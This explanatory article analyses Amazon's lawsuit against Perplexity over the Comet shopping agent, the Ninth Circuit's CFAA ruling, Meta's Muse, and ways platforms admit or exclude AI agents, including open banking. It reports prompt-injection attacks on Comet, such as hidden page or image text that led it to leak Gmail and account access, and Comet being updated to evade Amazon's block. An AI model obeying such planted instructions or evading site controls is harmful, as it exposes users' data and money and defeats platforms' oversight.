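Amazon noticed Comet shopping in its store in early August 2025 and contacted Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon alleges he denied Comet was "agentic", although Perplexity marketed it that way. On 19 August, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version that got past it.

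Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sent Kaba's letter on 31 October. It sued on 4 November under the CFAA and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Amazon argued in its complaint that trespassing with "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

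Amazon's rules require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that followed both rules could compare products but couldn't log in to buy one. Kaba's letter presented the dispute as mainly about transparency, but the second rule restricts even agents that identify themselves.

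### An injunction that never took effect

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a lawsuit. She found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, and had sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Amazon had shown well over $5,000 in costs, including employees' time spent building tools to block Comet.

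Judge Chesney relied on Power Ventures, in which a platform's cease-and-desist letter overrode its users' consent. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data its agents had collected there, according to Mondaq.

The judge gave Perplexity a week to ask the Ninth Circuit to step in, and the Ninth Circuit paused the order on 16 March. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the pause would last for the whole appeal, so Comet's users could keep using it to shop on Amazon.

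At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said, "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Stockopedia reported. He suggested one in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. Perplexity instead compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout. Amazon replied that Comet does much more than that, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't choose between the analogies, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). They looked at which computers communicate with Amazon's.

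### Who "accesses" Amazon?

The court's 4 August opinion relied on how Comet works. Comet's Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but only the browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon. The judges thought EFF's brief explained this most clearly, and Rijo reports that they found its account consistent with both companies' descriptions.

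From there, the reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Following Van Buren, to access a computer means to enter it, or a part of it.
2. "Whoever" means a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, "however advanced" it is, so it can't be the one doing the accessing.
3. Perplexity is a company, but its servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions doesn't, by itself, amount to entering Amazon's computers.
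4. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

This allowed the court to distinguish Power Ventures. That case was mostly about authorization, and the judges had assumed without much analysis that Power had accessed Facebook's computers, as Ropes & Gray explains. Power's own systems had also caused the messages to be sent on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The court found Comet closer to BrandTotal's later extension, which recorded only what Facebook had already sent to the user. Comet is more active than the extension, but in both cases the developer's servers did not contact the platform's servers directly.

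The third step is the easiest to dispute. A user might type "buy me a good kettle for under $40" and let the model on Perplexity's servers choose every link and button. Amazon argued that servers directing each step aren't passive, and it seems odd that a company could avoid liability by routing its instructions through a customer's laptop. But Congress wrote the CFAA to punish break-ins. A support technician who tells a customer over the phone where to click on a bank's website hasn't accessed the bank's computers, and the court was reluctant to treat software that gives such instructions differently.

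The reasoning is less convincing for the California law, which also applies to a person who *causes* unauthorized access. The court held that Amazon's two claims "rise and fall together" because the user is also the one causing the access, but a company whose servers choose each click arguably causes it too.

The judges were also worried about Comet's users. Because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one, courts interpret its ambiguities in the defendant's favor under the rule of lenity. If Perplexity's access to Amazon were illegal, the court reasoned, the law "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for helping it. Someone who used Comet to buy a kettle from their own account might have committed a crime. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers for retailers, notes that Judge John Hinderaker warned of unintended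 consequences from applying a 1986 law to AI agents.

### Harm and the public interest

To get a preliminary injunction, a company usually has to show that it has a good legal claim, that it will probably suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the order is fair to both sides and in the public interest.

The court found for Perplexity on all of these. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the court found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing, and considered its concern that Comet might miss the best price or product comparatively weak and abstract. The court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

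These findings could matter even if Amazon drops its hacking claims. If it asks for another preliminary injunction, this time based on breach of contract, it will probably need better evidence of harm. But it could seek damages without showing that money can't repair the harm.

### What the ruling leaves open

The court decided only what "access" means in the CFAA, as applied to Comet's Assistant on Amazon.com and on the evidence it had. The decision was a preliminary one about whether Amazon was likely to win. The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including under tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as trespass). It added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

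An agent that runs in its maker's cloud might fare worse in court than Comet, because the maker couldn't argue that its servers never contact Amazon's. Power Ventures suggests the users' permission wouldn't be enough to authorize access if Amazon had sent the maker a cease-and-desist letter.

The maker of a cloud agent could still argue that the user is the one accessing Amazon. In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, Eric Goldman points to the Cablevision case, which involved a service that let customers record television programs on the company's equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Similarly, a person who tells a cloud agent to buy a kettle could be seen as the one accessing Amazon. But the Ninth Circuit gave so much weight to direct contact between servers that relying on this argument would be risky for a developer.

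Cooley notes that the result might also differ for a more autonomous agent. If someone tells an agent to buy a kettle when a good one drops below $25, and the agent buys one three weeks later while they are asleep, it is harder to say that the user entered Amazon's computers that night, even if the agent runs on their laptop.

Most of Amazon's complaints have little to do with whether an agent runs locally or in the cloud. A cloud agent could buy the same kettle, open the same account pages, and be just as bad at finding a low price. But the ruling gives developers a legal reason to run the browser on the user's computer, which may also benefit users because their passwords can stay there.

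### Amazon tries again

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona, 2026, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*). Amazon called Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

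On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The statement was presumably that those servers never contact Amazon's, since the ruling depended on that claim. If Amazon can prove that they do, it could argue that Perplexity itself accesses Amazon, and the hacking claims might succeed after all.

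For now this is only an accusation, and Amazon will have to explain why its account of Comet seemed to match Perplexity's during the appeal. Amazon may have learned more about the servers since then.

Constantin reports that the amended complaint relies on contract law. A contract claim avoids the question of who "accesses" what, but it depends on who agreed to Amazon's terms. Amazon's customers did, but Perplexity doesn't become a party to those agreements just because a customer uses Comet.

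However, Perplexity has had its own Amazon accounts, including Prime accounts, and Amazon could argue that Perplexity accepted its terms when it opened those accounts. Amazon could also try to enforce Perplexity's November 2024 promise to keep agents off Amazon. That promise is much more relevant to the dispute, but Kaba's letter doesn't quote a written agreement, so it might be hard to prove exactly what Perplexity promised.

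Amazon could also sue for tortious interference, which here would mean wrongly getting Amazon's customers to break their contracts. Wilson Sonsini lists this among the claims still available, along with trespass to chattels and the DMCA's rule against bypassing technical protection. Perplexity's August 2025 update could be important evidence for a DMCA claim, because it got past a barrier that Amazon had put up specifically to stop Comet. Amazon would still have to show that the barrier protected copyrighted material.

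### Disclosure, security and choice

Even someone who wants AI agents to shop on Amazon could object to how Perplexity behaved. Amazon says Perplexity broke a promise to stay off its site, refused to let Comet identify itself and evaded a block within a day. If Amazon can't tell Comet from an ordinary customer, it can't easily limit the damage when someone finds a flaw in Comet.

People have found such flaws. Kaba cited press reports of an attack called CometJacking, in which a single click could make the assistant steal its user's data. He also cited a report on security audits by the companies Brave and Guardio, in which Comet followed a link in an obvious phishing email and prompted its user to enter their bank login. The flaws in the report are real even though Brave makes a rival browser. Kaba also complained that Perplexity's terms disclaim responsibility for data security.

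Amazon's point about personalization is weaker. Kaba argued that Amazon uses each customer's browsing and shopping history to help them find products, and that Comet degrades this experience. But Comet logs in as the customer, so Amazon can still personalize the pages it sends. Comet may ignore some of Amazon's suggestions, but human shoppers may too.

In discussing Meta's agent Muse, Amazon also compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon could say the same of Comet, but the comparison fits Perplexity's old feature better. That feature bought things through Perplexity's accounts, whereas Comet orders through the customer's own account.

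Perplexity mainly argues that Amazon's customers are entitled to use their own accounts, and that they choose whether to install Comet and what to ask it to do. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief jointly with the ACLU, welcomed the ruling as "a win for user control" and said that computer crime laws shouldn't penalize tools that automate a person's access to their own information. Perplexity also argued that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" people with ads, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026).

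User choice is a good answer to the complaint that Comet might pick a worse product, but a weaker answer to the security complaint. Few users can judge the risk of an attack like CometJacking, and Amazon might have to deal with any fraudulent orders that result.

User choice also doesn't justify hiding the agent, since Comet could serve its user and still identify itself. In practice, though, Amazon would then have kept Comet out of customers' accounts. Amazon would have a stronger case for disclosure if it let agents buy things for customers when they identify themselves and meet a published security standard.

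### What do users risk now?

If users are the ones accessing Amazon, they may also be the ones breaking its rules. Goldman asks what the ruling means for Comet's users, including whether Amazon could now bring hacking or other claims against them.

A hacking claim against an ordinary customer looks weak. The customer has Amazon's permission to log in, and the Ninth Circuit held in Power Ventures that breaking a site's terms doesn't by itself violate the CFAA. The risk would be greater for someone who kept using an agent after Amazon had closed their account or told them directly to stay off the site.

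A contract claim is easier to imagine because Amazon's customers have accepted its terms. Amazon would gain little by suing someone over a $30 kettle, but it could suspend their account. That threat might be enough to make a regular customer stop using an agent.

Goldman doesn't think there is an easy solution. If courts enforce every restriction in a website's terms, people could face serious legal trouble for everyday browsing, because hardly anyone checks the terms of every site they visit. But Amazon made its wishes clear, and websites need some legal power to stop hostile attacks. Goldman expects websites to claim more of that power than they need.

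He also points out that a court could treat a software company as the one acting if the company does enough to help its users. The Ninth Circuit didn't say how much help that would take. Goldman expects this to lead to inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits, which Amazon can afford better than most agent developers can. Users would also have trouble knowing their legal position, because two agents can look the same on screen even if one contacts Amazon from the user's laptop and the other from a data center.

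## How can a platform keep agents out without a court order?

A platform can block an agent without going to court. Amazon, which has not managed to stop Comet in court, began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026. Meta had released that agent in the US earlier that month. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a popup, quoted by Constantin, that read, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". The popup also said that Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions.

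Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta had refused. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, seemed to capture login details, scraped account data, and showed people products that didn't reflect their shopping history. It also complained that Meta had never said Muse would use the store.

Meta had addressed the password complaint when it launched Muse. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud. According to Meta (2026), passwords go into secure storage on that machine, where Muse can use them without seeing them. A separate agent called Sentinel must approve everything Muse sends to the internet. Muse also asks its user before buying anything, and can pay with a card number that works only once.

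Both companies could be right about the passwords. Meta says that the language model can't see them, while Amazon complains that Muse stores them, which Meta doesn't deny. Hiding passwords from the model keeps a malicious web page from tricking it into revealing them, but doesn't protect them if someone breaks into the storage. Meta has promised to release a version of Muse later this year in which only the user holds the encryption key.

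Meta and Amazon are now negotiating, though it isn't clear whether they will agree. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reports that they have met several times and that the two major issues are advertising and how to handle search results. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in November that he hadn't ruled out admitting outside agents if they provided a "fair exchange of value".

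The kettle example suggests why a deal between Amazon and Meta is difficult. Amazon received $6.27 less when the shopper bought the organic kettle instead of the sponsored one. Meta plans to charge a small fee on purchases made through Muse. Assuming a 2% fee, Meta would earn 60 cents on a $30 kettle, so even handing over the whole fee wouldn't make up Amazon's loss. Meta could instead offer to show Amazon's sponsored products in Muse, but Muse's users might then pay more.

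Meta can wait because Muse can shop on many other platforms. Radar Digital's *Amazon and Meta negotiate unblocking of the Muse AI agent* (2026) lists Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify as partners. It also cites the fraud-prevention company Forter, which found that Muse placed 52% of the AI agent orders that Forter's merchants received in the week before Black Friday.

### Asking bots to stay away

The mildest way to exclude an agent is through the site's robots.txt file. This rule asks one of OpenAI's agents to stay off the whole site:

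```
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
```

A well-behaved bot downloads the file, looks for its own name and follows the rules listed there. The rules aren't legally binding, as eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes.

Amazon has used robots.txt more aggressively than its rivals. In August 2025 it added rules against bots from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to PPC Land. Walmart and eBay hadn't blocked AI bots this way at the time, Digiday reported. In November Amazon also blocked ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question that needs current information, according to Modern Retail (2025). The rules therefore disallow both software that looks up a kettle for one person and software that collects pages to train a model.

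Robots.txt was no use against Meta's Muse because Muse had no user-agent name for Amazon to list (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*).

A site can also have its server refuse any request with a particular user-agent string. This enforces the rule, but only against software that sends its real name in that string. Some companies publish the internet addresses their bots use, so a site can check whether a request came from the bot it names. Amazon does this for its web crawler, Amazonbot. The check doesn't work for an agent like Comet, whose requests come from its users' home connections.

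### Detecting agents by their behaviour

Bot detectors can look beyond what a visitor claims to be by combining many signals, such as where a connection comes from, how quickly requests arrive, whether the browser behaves like the one named in its requests, and how the account has behaved before. They usually turn these signals into a score, which the site uses to decide whether to let the visitor through, slow them down, show a puzzle or a warning, or block them.

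These signals are better at catching cloud agents than at catching Comet, which has its user's address, cookies and account history.

Detectors also make mistakes, and a shop can lose sales as a result. Suppose a shop gets a million visits a day, 1% of them from agents, and its detector catches 95% of agents but wrongly flags 1% of people. It would flag 9,500 agents and 9,900 people, so blocking everyone flagged would turn away more people than agents. These figures are invented, and a good detector may do better. People who use screen readers or privacy tools are probably more likely to be flagged, because their browsing looks less typical.

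Amazon has a legitimate reason to detect agents, and to want them to identify themselves, even if it eventually lets them in. According to RetailWire, Amazon said in its complaint against Perplexity that ads count as seen when an agent loads a page, so it has to find and remove those views before it charges advertisers. Doing so doesn't require keeping agents out.

### Rules and suspended accounts

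A platform can ban agents in its terms of service and enforce the ban against its own customers. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) reports that Amazon's terms have long prohibited "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". Amazon wrote that language with scrapers in mind. In March 2026 the law firm Cooley suggested that websites adopt terms that explicitly prohibit agents from entering accounts or buying things.

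eBay had already done so. Its user agreement, which took effect for existing members in February 2026, prohibits "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any process that tries to place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. The wording about human review sounds like a safety measure, and it would be a sensible one. But it appears in a list of examples of banned automation. An agent that asks its user to approve every purchase would still need eBay's permission.

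A platform that finds a customer breaking its terms can suspend the account without a court's approval, and the customer may learn very little about why. Fortune's *Amazon is canceling Prime accounts for violating its review policy* (2018) describes how Amazon closed the accounts of people it accused of breaking its rules on product reviews. Some admitted it, while others said they had no idea what they had done. One customer spent hours on the phone and learned only that she had violated the policy.

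Suspending customers for using an agent would cost a shop everything else they buy, so it would probably rely mostly on the threat.

### Checking the user's device

Device attestation goes further than detection, because the site gets a signed statement about the visitor's device and software. In 2023 Google engineers proposed a version for the web, called Web Environment Integrity. It would have worked roughly like this:

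1. A web page asks the browser for proof that it is running in a trustworthy environment.
2. The browser passes the request to an attester, such as the company that makes the operating system.
3. The attester checks the device and software and returns a signed statement.
4. The website checks the signature and decides how to treat the visitor.

One stated use of the proposal was to help sites show advertisers that people, not bots, were seeing their ads. Mozilla and the makers of Brave and Vivaldi opposed it. They worried that websites would refuse browsers that no major attester recognized, which could include new or user-modified ones. Google's engineers suggested withholding the statement on a small share of visits so that sites couldn't depend on it completely. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 in favor of a much narrower one for media embedded in Android apps.

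Web Environment Integrity could have let websites refuse to send a page to software they didn't trust, though it wouldn't have let them control what an ad blocker does to the page after they send it. The same would apply to AI browsers. Phone apps already have this kind of check through Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest, which banks use to look for tampered apps.

Attestation has an important gap, which is that a genuine app on a genuine phone can still have an agent pressing its buttons.

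### The Doubao phone

In December 2025 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, released a preview of a phone with its Doubao assistant built in. ZTE made the phone, the Nubia M153. A user could ask the assistant to find the cheapest kettle across several shopping apps, and it would open each app, read the screen and tap the buttons.

Operating systems normally stop one app from doing this inside another. Android makes an exception for accessibility services, which exist mainly to help disabled people and need the user's approval. Apple gives outside developers no equivalent on the iPhone. ByteDance didn't need an accessibility service because it worked with the phone's maker, which gave Doubao a permission that ordinary apps can't get.

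Within days, some users found that they couldn't stay logged in to WeChat while the assistant was operating it. WeChat's owner, Tencent, said it had done nothing special and that its existing security measures might have been triggered. ByteDance then removed the assistant's ability to use WeChat. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, its affiliate's payment app Alipay and several banking apps also displayed warnings or stopped working with the assistant. ByteDance soon restricted the assistant in financial apps and some games too.

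Doubao had permission from the phone's owner and manufacturer, but it still needed the apps to cooperate. Users also had little bargaining power, because a person in China who loses WeChat loses contact with most of the people they know, while a shopper turned away by Amazon can use Walmart instead.

The banks had good reason to be nervous, because criminals also empty people's accounts with software that reads the screen and presses buttons. That reason is less convincing when an agent is comparing prices on Taobao. In January 2026 Alibaba connected its own assistant, Qwen, to Taobao and let it place orders.

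### Should an agent give its name?

Amazon says it wants agents to be open about what they are. ChatGPT-User identifies itself, and Amazon responded by asking it to leave. Amazon accuses Muse and Comet, which didn't identify themselves, of a lack of transparency. Developers who see this will conclude that identifying an agent mostly makes it easier to block. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents.

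Perplexity argues that a user's agent should be indistinguishable from the user. The history of browsers somewhat supports this. Educated Guesswork points out that even Chrome's user-agent string contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari", for much the same reason that Brave and Vivaldi use Chrome's string.

When a browser identifies itself as a different browser, a person still decides what to click. An agent makes many of those decisions itself, so a shop has more reason to want to know which agent it is dealing with than which browser.

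Developers currently have an incentive to disguise their agents. If a shop refuses every agent that identifies itself, only disguised ones get in, and those are probably not the safest. Admitting any agent that meets a published standard would give developers a reason to identify theirs.

### Signed identities

A user-agent string is easy to copy, unlike the signatures that ChatGPT's cloud browser adds to its requests. Web Bot Auth is the set of drafts from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that would extend such signatures to other agents. According to a glossary entry titled *Web Bot Auth* and the IETF draft, it works like this:

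1. The agent's maker creates a pair of keys, long numbers that are mathematically linked. The private key makes signatures and the public key checks them.
2. The maker publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
3. When the agent requests a page, it signs parts of the request with the private key. It attaches the signature and a pointer to the public key.
4. The shop, or a security company that protects the shop, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
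5. If the signature is valid, the shop knows which company's agent sent the request and can decide what to do with it.

Signatures expire quickly so that nobody can record one and reuse it. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, recommends that they last about a minute, according to another explainer, *web-bot-auth*.

The system suits agents that run in the cloud. A shared private key can't stay secret in a browser installed on millions of laptops, because anyone with a copy of the browser could try to extract the key. Comet would need another arrangement, such as a separate key for each user, which could make its users easier to track.

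A valid signature proves who operates an agent, but not that the agent is safe or loyal, or that a real customer sent it. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let makers publish a "card" that states an agent's purpose and expected request rate. The maker writes the card, so a shop would still have to decide whether to believe it.

Anyone can create a pair of keys in seconds, so the important decision is whose keys a site accepts. Each site can choose for itself, but a small shop won't research hundreds of agents and will probably use a list from Cloudflare or another security company. Card networks may also influence which agents are accepted. PPC Land reports that Visa and Mastercard began working with Cloudflare in October 2025 on ways for shops to recognise legitimate shopping agents.

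This could leave a few companies deciding which agents most of the web admits. OpenAI and Meta would have little trouble getting on their lists. A student who writes an agent for her own use could sign every request correctly and still find that no shop recognises her. Platforms are also shaping the rules, since employees of Cloudflare and Amazon helped write the registry draft, according to *web-bot-auth*. Their involvement may make the standard more practical, but the standard doesn't require sites to admit or refuse any agent.

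### Official channels

Some shops do admit agents, through channels built for the purpose. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, along with a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT. At launch, a purchase went roughly as follows:

1. The shop gave OpenAI a list of its products, with prices and stock.
2. ChatGPT showed a kettle from that list to a user who asked for one.
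3. When the user chose to buy it, ChatGPT contacted the shop's server, which returned the total with tax and delivery.
4. The user confirmed, and Stripe issued a payment token that worked only for that shop and up to that amount.
5. The shop accepted or declined the order, took the payment and sent the kettle.

This was safer than handing over a password, because ChatGPT never entered the customer's account at the shop and a thief could do little with a stolen token. The shop also controlled what it offered and could turn down an order.

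Google has two protocols of its own. The Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, uses signed records of what the user authorised, such as buying a kettle for no more than $40. The Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google announced in January 2026 with Shopify, Walmart, Target and others, lets a shop publish a list of what agents can do there, such as check out.

Anybody can read these protocols and build software that follows them, but each shop chooses which agents to deal with and on what terms. An official channel, like Reddit's paid API, can also become more expensive or close. The agent's maker has power over the shops too. OpenAI charged sellers a fee on completed purchases. It said the fee didn't affect which products ChatGPT showed, but whether a shop had joined the checkout scheme was one factor in ranking shops that sold the same product. A cheaper shop that hadn't joined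 could therefore lose the sale.

Retailers have their own doubts about shopping agents. In PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*, the retail analyst Sucharita Kodali warns that shops could end up paying "a toll on someone else's highway" for sales they would have made anyway. The risk is greatest for a large shop like Amazon, which already has the customers and so has the least need to sell through agents.

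### Which exclusions does security justify?

Agents do create new risks. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by Brave in which someone asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page. Hidden instructions on the page led Comet to give the attacker access to the user's Perplexity account and Gmail messages. Brave later found that nearly invisible text inside an image could also carry instructions, according to PPC Land.

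A shop's own pages can also contain such instructions, because sellers write the listings and customers write the reviews. A dishonest seller could instruct agents to choose its kettle by hiding text in the product photo.

The case for excluding an agent depends on what it is doing. An agent that reads a shop's public pages without logging in has no password that could be stolen and can't buy anything. If it makes too many requests, the shop can limit how many it accepts. Security is therefore a poor reason to block ChatGPT-User when it looks up the price of a kettle.

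Stored passwords are a stronger reason. A company that holds logins for millions of people attracts thieves, who could use someone's Amazon password to see their address and order history and spend their money. A shop could reasonably refuse agents that keep passwords if it offered a safer way in, such as a token that lets the agent search and buy but not change the delivery address. Amazon doesn't appear to offer shopping agents anything like this. Without an alternative, a ban on storing passwords in practice stops cloud agents from shopping from a customer's account.

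The risk of hidden instructions justifies limiting what a logged-in agent can do. The obvious limit is to require the user to approve each purchase, as Muse already does. Shopify's policy also calls for this kind of human review. A user would catch an order for an unwanted iPad, but wouldn't know that hidden text had made the agent pass over a better kettle. Approval also wouldn't stop the agent from leaking data before checkout. A shop could reduce those risks by keeping agents out of the parts of an account they don't need.

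A shop is justified in blocking an agent completely from customers' accounts if researchers find a serious flaw in the agent and its maker won't fix it. The shop should name the flaw and lift the block when the maker has fixed it. Amazon has publicly objected to how Muse handles passwords, but also to a lack of personalised recommendations, which has nothing to do with security.

Amazon wants agents to respect a shop's decision not to take part, but its own agent hasn't always done so. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes the case of Sarah Burzio, who sells stationery and doesn't use Amazon. Around Christmas 2025, she discovered that Amazon had copied her listings and that its Buy For Me agent was ordering from her site for Amazon's customers. Amazon said that shops could opt out. Meta isn't consistent either, since it has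 restricted rival chatbots on WhatsApp.

The negotiations over Muse also hint at Amazon's priorities. Herrera's anonymous sources say Amazon's executives are worried about ad revenue, the quality of Muse's search results and their relationship with customers. The companies are also discussing how Muse would connect, which could cover passwords. But if they agree on ads and Amazon then admits a Muse that works much as it does now, it will be hard to believe that security was the main reason for the block.

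## Can the law make platforms admit agents?

EU law requires banks to let licensed companies read a customer's accounts, and make payments from them, if the customer agrees, so a bank can't turn away these companies' software the way Amazon turned away Muse. This arrangement, called open banking, is the main test so far of mandated access, a legal duty on a company to let outside software reach its service or its users' data. Banks had much the same reasons to resist as shops do now. They worried about fraud, and they preferred customers to use the bank's own app, where the bank could offer them loans.

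### From passwords to licences

Budgeting apps began by logging in as their customers. Mint, an American app launched in 2007, showed all of a person's accounts on one screen. It asked for the password to each account, then logged in and copied the balances and transactions from the bank's pages. This needed no permission from the bank, but it was risky. An app that only had to read a balance held a password that might also let it move money. The bank couldn't easily tell the app from a thief, and a customer who wanted to cut off one app had to change the password, which cut off the others too.

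The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since January 2018, replaced this with licensed access. It typically works like this:

1. A company registers with a national regulator to read accounts, or gets a fuller licence to make payments. It also obtains a digital certificate that identifies it to banks.
2. A customer chooses her bank in the company's app, which sends her to the bank's own login page.
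3. She logs in there and approves the access, usually with a second check such as a fingerprint.
4. The bank gives the app a token, which the app uses to fetch her data.

The bank can't insist on a contract with the company first. It can refuse access only if it has evidence of fraud or unauthorised use, and it has to report the refusal to its regulator.

Technical rules that took effect in September 2019 also cover bank interfaces that don't work. If five requests in a row go unanswered for 30 seconds, a licensed company may use the customer's ordinary login page instead, as long as it identifies itself. Regulators can exempt a bank from providing this fallback if its interface is good enough, which gives the bank a reason to maintain the interface.

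Uptake was slow at first. In the UK, which adopted PSD2 before leaving the EU, Open Banking Limited counted about a million users in early 2020 and more than 13 million in March 2025. The UK's competition authority had also ordered the nine largest banks to build a common interface, whereas PSD2 let each bank design its own. The common interface probably helped, though the British figures don't measure how much.

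Companies that used the interfaces complained about them. In 2020 the European Banking Authority listed obstacles that banks had created, such as making customers prove their identity twice or type in their account number. A European Commission review in 2023 found that the interfaces' quality still varied. Banks complained that they had paid to build the interfaces and couldn't charge for the data. In November 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed on new rules that include a list of prohibited obstacles.

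So the law made banks admit outside software, but regulators have spent years on the details of that access. A shop that had to admit agents could create similar obstacles, such as asking the customer to log in again for every search.

### The American rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gave US consumers a right to their financial data in 2010, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not issue a full rule until October 2024. The rule required banks to give customers, and companies the customers authorised, at least 24 months of transactions through a reliable interface, free of charge. The companies could use the data only for the service the customer had asked for, not for targeted advertising, and had to ask for permission again every year. The largest banks would have had to comply from April 2026.

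Bank groups sued on the day the CFPB issued the rule. In 2025, under new leadership, the bureau first asked the court to strike the rule down and then said it would rewrite it. That October, a federal judge in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished the rewrite.

Meanwhile, in July 2025, JPMorgan told the aggregators, companies such as Plaid that collect bank data for many apps, what it would charge them. According to a JPMorgan memo reported by CNBC, these companies made 1.89 billion requests in June, and customers initiated only 13% of them. That supports JPMorgan's complaint about the load on its systems, but the other 87% weren't necessarily useless, because budgeting apps have to refresh their data in the background to stay up to date. By November JPMorgan had agreements with the companies behind more than 95% of the requests.

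The argument in the US has since moved from whether banks must share data to what they can charge for it (PYMNTS, *Open Banking Moves From Data Rights to Data Pricing*, 2026). The CFPB is moving to lift the ban on fees, according to *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (PYMNTS, 2026). In early August, the Trump administration was reviewing the CFPB's new proposal (Berry, *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*, 2026). Experts expect either the banks or the fintech companies to sue, depending on the fees (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026). The CFPB appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

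Some critics object to mandated sharing itself. *Your bank data are being stolen* (Marchand, 2026) argues that the rule forced banks to hand data to aggregators and raised the risk of identity theft. The risk is real, but the CFPB never got to enforce the rule, so today's sharing relies mostly on private contracts and customers' passwords. Even with the official interfaces, customers still use passwords to prove who they are to the bank. *40 million Americans are unnecessarily locked out of open banking* (Shah, 2026) points out that this excludes people who don't bank online.

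### Would these laws cover an AI agent?

The Dodd-Frank Act defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". Congress was thinking of people and companies, not software, so the law would probably treat the AI agent's maker as the representative. The 2024 rule did not exclude companies for using language models in their products. The maker would have had to follow the rule's limits on using data, which would have made training a general model on customers' transactions hard to justify.

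In August 2025 the CFPB asked the public whether "representative" should cover only those who owe the consumer a fiduciary duty. If the final rule adopts that limit, an agent's maker might have to accept a legal duty of loyalty before claiming access to a bank's data. Most budgeting apps probably couldn't meet that standard now.

In Europe, the maker of an agent that reads accounts for its users would need to register, and one that also pays for things would need the fuller licence. The customer normally has to approve each online payment, and the approval applies only to that amount and that seller. This protects users well if someone tricks the agent, but an agent that finds a good price while its user is asleep may have to wait for approval before buying.

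Both laws are also limited to banking. They could help an agent work out whether its user can afford a kettle, but they don't require any shop to sell the agent one.

### What the Digital Markets Act opens

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers more kinds of platform. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates. The first gatekeepers have had to comply since March 2024. Three of the duties could help agents.

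| Duty | What it could give an agent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Data portability: a gatekeeper must give users, or companies they authorise, free and continuous access to the users' data | A user's order history from Amazon | Searching Amazon's products or placing an order |
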